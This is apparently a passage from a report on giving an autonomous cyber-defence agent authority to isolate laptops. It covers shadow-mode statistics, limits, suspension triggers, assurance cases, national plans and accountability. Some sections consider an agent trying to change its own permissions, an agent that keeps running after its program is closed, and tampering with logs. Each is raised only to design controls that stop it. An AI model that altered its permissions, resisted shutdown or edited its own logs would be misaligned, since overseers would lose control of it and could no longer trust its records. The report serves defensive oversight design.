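At the recommendation stage, the analyst is responsible for checking the evidence properly, but the head of security operations is responsible for the quality of the recommendations and the time analysts have to judge them. Otherwise, the company could blame an analyst for missing one of a hundred wrong recommendations in a day.

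### What 30 days of shadow mode establish

At 110 alarms a day, 30 days of shadow mode produce about 3,300 alarms. Suppose investigators check them all and find that 297, or 9%, are right. The 95% interval is

$$0.09 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.09\times 0.91}{3300}} \approx 0.09 \pm 0.01$$

or about 8% to 10%. That is well above the 1% break-even point for laptops and well below the 17% for the payment server. If investigators checked only a random tenth of the alarms and found the same share to be right, the interval would run from about 6% to 12%, so the company could reach the same conclusions with far less work.

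The interval accounts only for random variation. It assumes that alarms are independent, so it is too narrow if a single program caused hundreds of them. The thirty days also include only one monthly invoice run and probably no year-end accounts. And the payment server may have raised only a few of the 3,300 alarms, in which case the company still knows very little about how reliable that server's alarms are.

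For laptops, passing the 1% test is necessary but not sufficient. During office hours, when an analyst can step in, the break-even point of 9.1% falls inside the interval, so the data don't show whether daytime isolation is worthwhile. The case for delegating is much stronger overnight.

According to Turner, though, the NCSC suggests that organisations might begin experimenting with autonomous agents in office hours, then extend the experiments to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. A daytime trial would cost the company little. If 9% of alarms are right, isolating a laptop at once instead of waiting for the analyst loses an average of £5 per alarm. The company could use a few weeks of daytime isolations to find practical problems while people are there to fix them, then let the agent act at night.

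Isolations made at night need to last longer, because one that ends after an hour would reconnect an infected laptop long before the analyst arrives at eight. If isolations last until morning, the limit of 20 an hour allows the agent to take 280 laptops offline between six in the evening and eight in the morning, at a cost of up to £140,000 if every isolation is wrong and costs £500. If alarms arrive evenly through the day, about 64 would come in those 14 hours. A separate limit of 100 a night would allow for a busier night than that and reduce the maximum cost to £50,000.

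The company also has to check its £500 estimate. If one wrong isolation in 100 affects a machine that runs something important, about 30 of the 3,003 false alarms in shadow mode will have involved such machines. Staff can look up what each flagged laptop does and remove the important ones from the permitted list before the agent isolates anything. They also need to try isolating and reconnecting some of the IT department's own laptops, because shadow mode can't show whether reconnection works.

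Finally, the company's leaders have to accept that the agent would wrongly isolate about 58 laptops on an average night. Many would belong to people who have gone home, but the help desk must be ready to reconnect the rest before work starts.

### Taking authority back

A useful trigger for withdrawing authority detects real deterioration but is rarely set off by chance. Suppose analysts keep investigating 11 randomly chosen alarms a day, or 77 a week. If 9% of alarms are right, they should find about seven real attacks a week. The company could suspend the agent's authority over laptops after any week in which they find two or fewer. If the true share is still 9%, this would happen by chance about once every nine months. If the share has fallen to 1%, the chance of suspension in any given week would be about 96%.

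Events that call for immediate suspension include a failed reconnection, an attempt by the agent to change its own permissions, and evidence that someone has staged an alarm. The Five Eyes guidance similarly recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A new version of the agent should return to shadow mode.

Closing the agent's program may not be enough to stop it. The NCSC advises organisations to be ready to restrict an agent's network access quickly and, for an LLM agent, to cut its connection to the underlying model. The company should rehearse these steps with the agent running.

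Switching off the agent can also do harm if it reconnects every isolated laptop, including any that an attacker controls. The stop command should block new actions but leave existing isolations in place until a person has checked them or they expire. Attackers may also stage false alarms to get the agent suspended, so the company should have an analyst on call who can take over at night.

### The assurance case

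Before each increase in authority, the company can set out its reasons in an assurance case, a structured document that gives a specific claim, the argument for it, the evidence for each step of the argument and the remaining doubts. QinetiQ's evaluation process for military agents could supply such evidence, but the company would still need to explain why the test results justify a particular decision.

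For the laptops, the claim might be that letting this version of the agent isolate laptops on the permitted list between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. will prevent more harm than it causes. The argument is that this claim holds if all four statements in the table are true.

| Statement | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms are right often enough | A random sample of shadow-mode alarms | Attackers may stage alarms, and the month may not have been typical |
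| A wrong isolation costs little | Checks on what each flagged laptop does | Someone may start using a laptop for something important |
| The company can undo an isolation | Trials on the IT department's laptops | Nobody has reconnected 100 laptops in one morning |
| The agent cannot exceed its limits | Attempts to send forbidden commands | The gateway may have an undiscovered flaw |

Writing the case this way shows which doubts matter most. If the second statement is wrong, the break-even point could rise to 9.9%, which would remove most of the justification. It matters less if the month was unusual, because the share of correct alarms could halve and still be far above 1%.

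People who want to use an agent may leave awkward evidence out of the case for it. Someone outside the project should try to disprove that case, and the accountable person should sign a list of the doubts that remain. The case should also state what would make it expire, such as a new version of the agent or a change to the network.

### National plans and responsibility for mistakes

Britain's planned Cyber Shield would raise these questions on a national scale. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports an update on the plan from Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer. Some of its agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does, while others would contain or repair them, without necessarily needing human intervention. The agents would work within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators, and share what they learned with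 agents in other organisations. The plan also includes rapid nationwide action, such as blocking malicious web domains. The NCSC intends to start with defenders in government and critical sectors.

Haigh acknowledges "significant delivery challenges". Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio doubts that organisations with old equipment and slow patching can defend themselves at machine speed, and warns that the agents could make existing weaknesses worse. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks who will act on the flaws the agents find. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse points out that many British organisations are exposed by weak passwords and poor configuration rather than by sophisticated AI attacks.

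Shared agents also make authority harder to assign. If a national system wrongly blocked a supplier's domain, every company that uses the supplier could lose service, including companies that had never agreed to the block. Each company would need to know whom to call and who could lift the block. Shared warnings could also spread the same mistake to other agents.

Responsibility can be unclear even inside one organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. Those people also need to be able to follow what the agents do. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which about 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly 90 agents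 each, a ratio that makes it much harder to trace who is responsible for an action. The company can keep its own records usable by logging each action with the alarm that prompted it, the agent's version and the person who granted the authority, and by storing these logs where the agent can't alter them.

None of this official guidance settles who pays for a defensive agent's mistakes. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their own policies, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency expects government bodies to document who is accountable for autonomous decisions. An internal policy can make the head of IT accountable for laptops isolated by mistake, but it can't make a vendor pay for lost sales or prevent a customer from suing. Before letting the agent isolate laptops, the company should settle the vendor's share of such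 losses in its contract and check whether its insurance covers an outage caused by its own defences.
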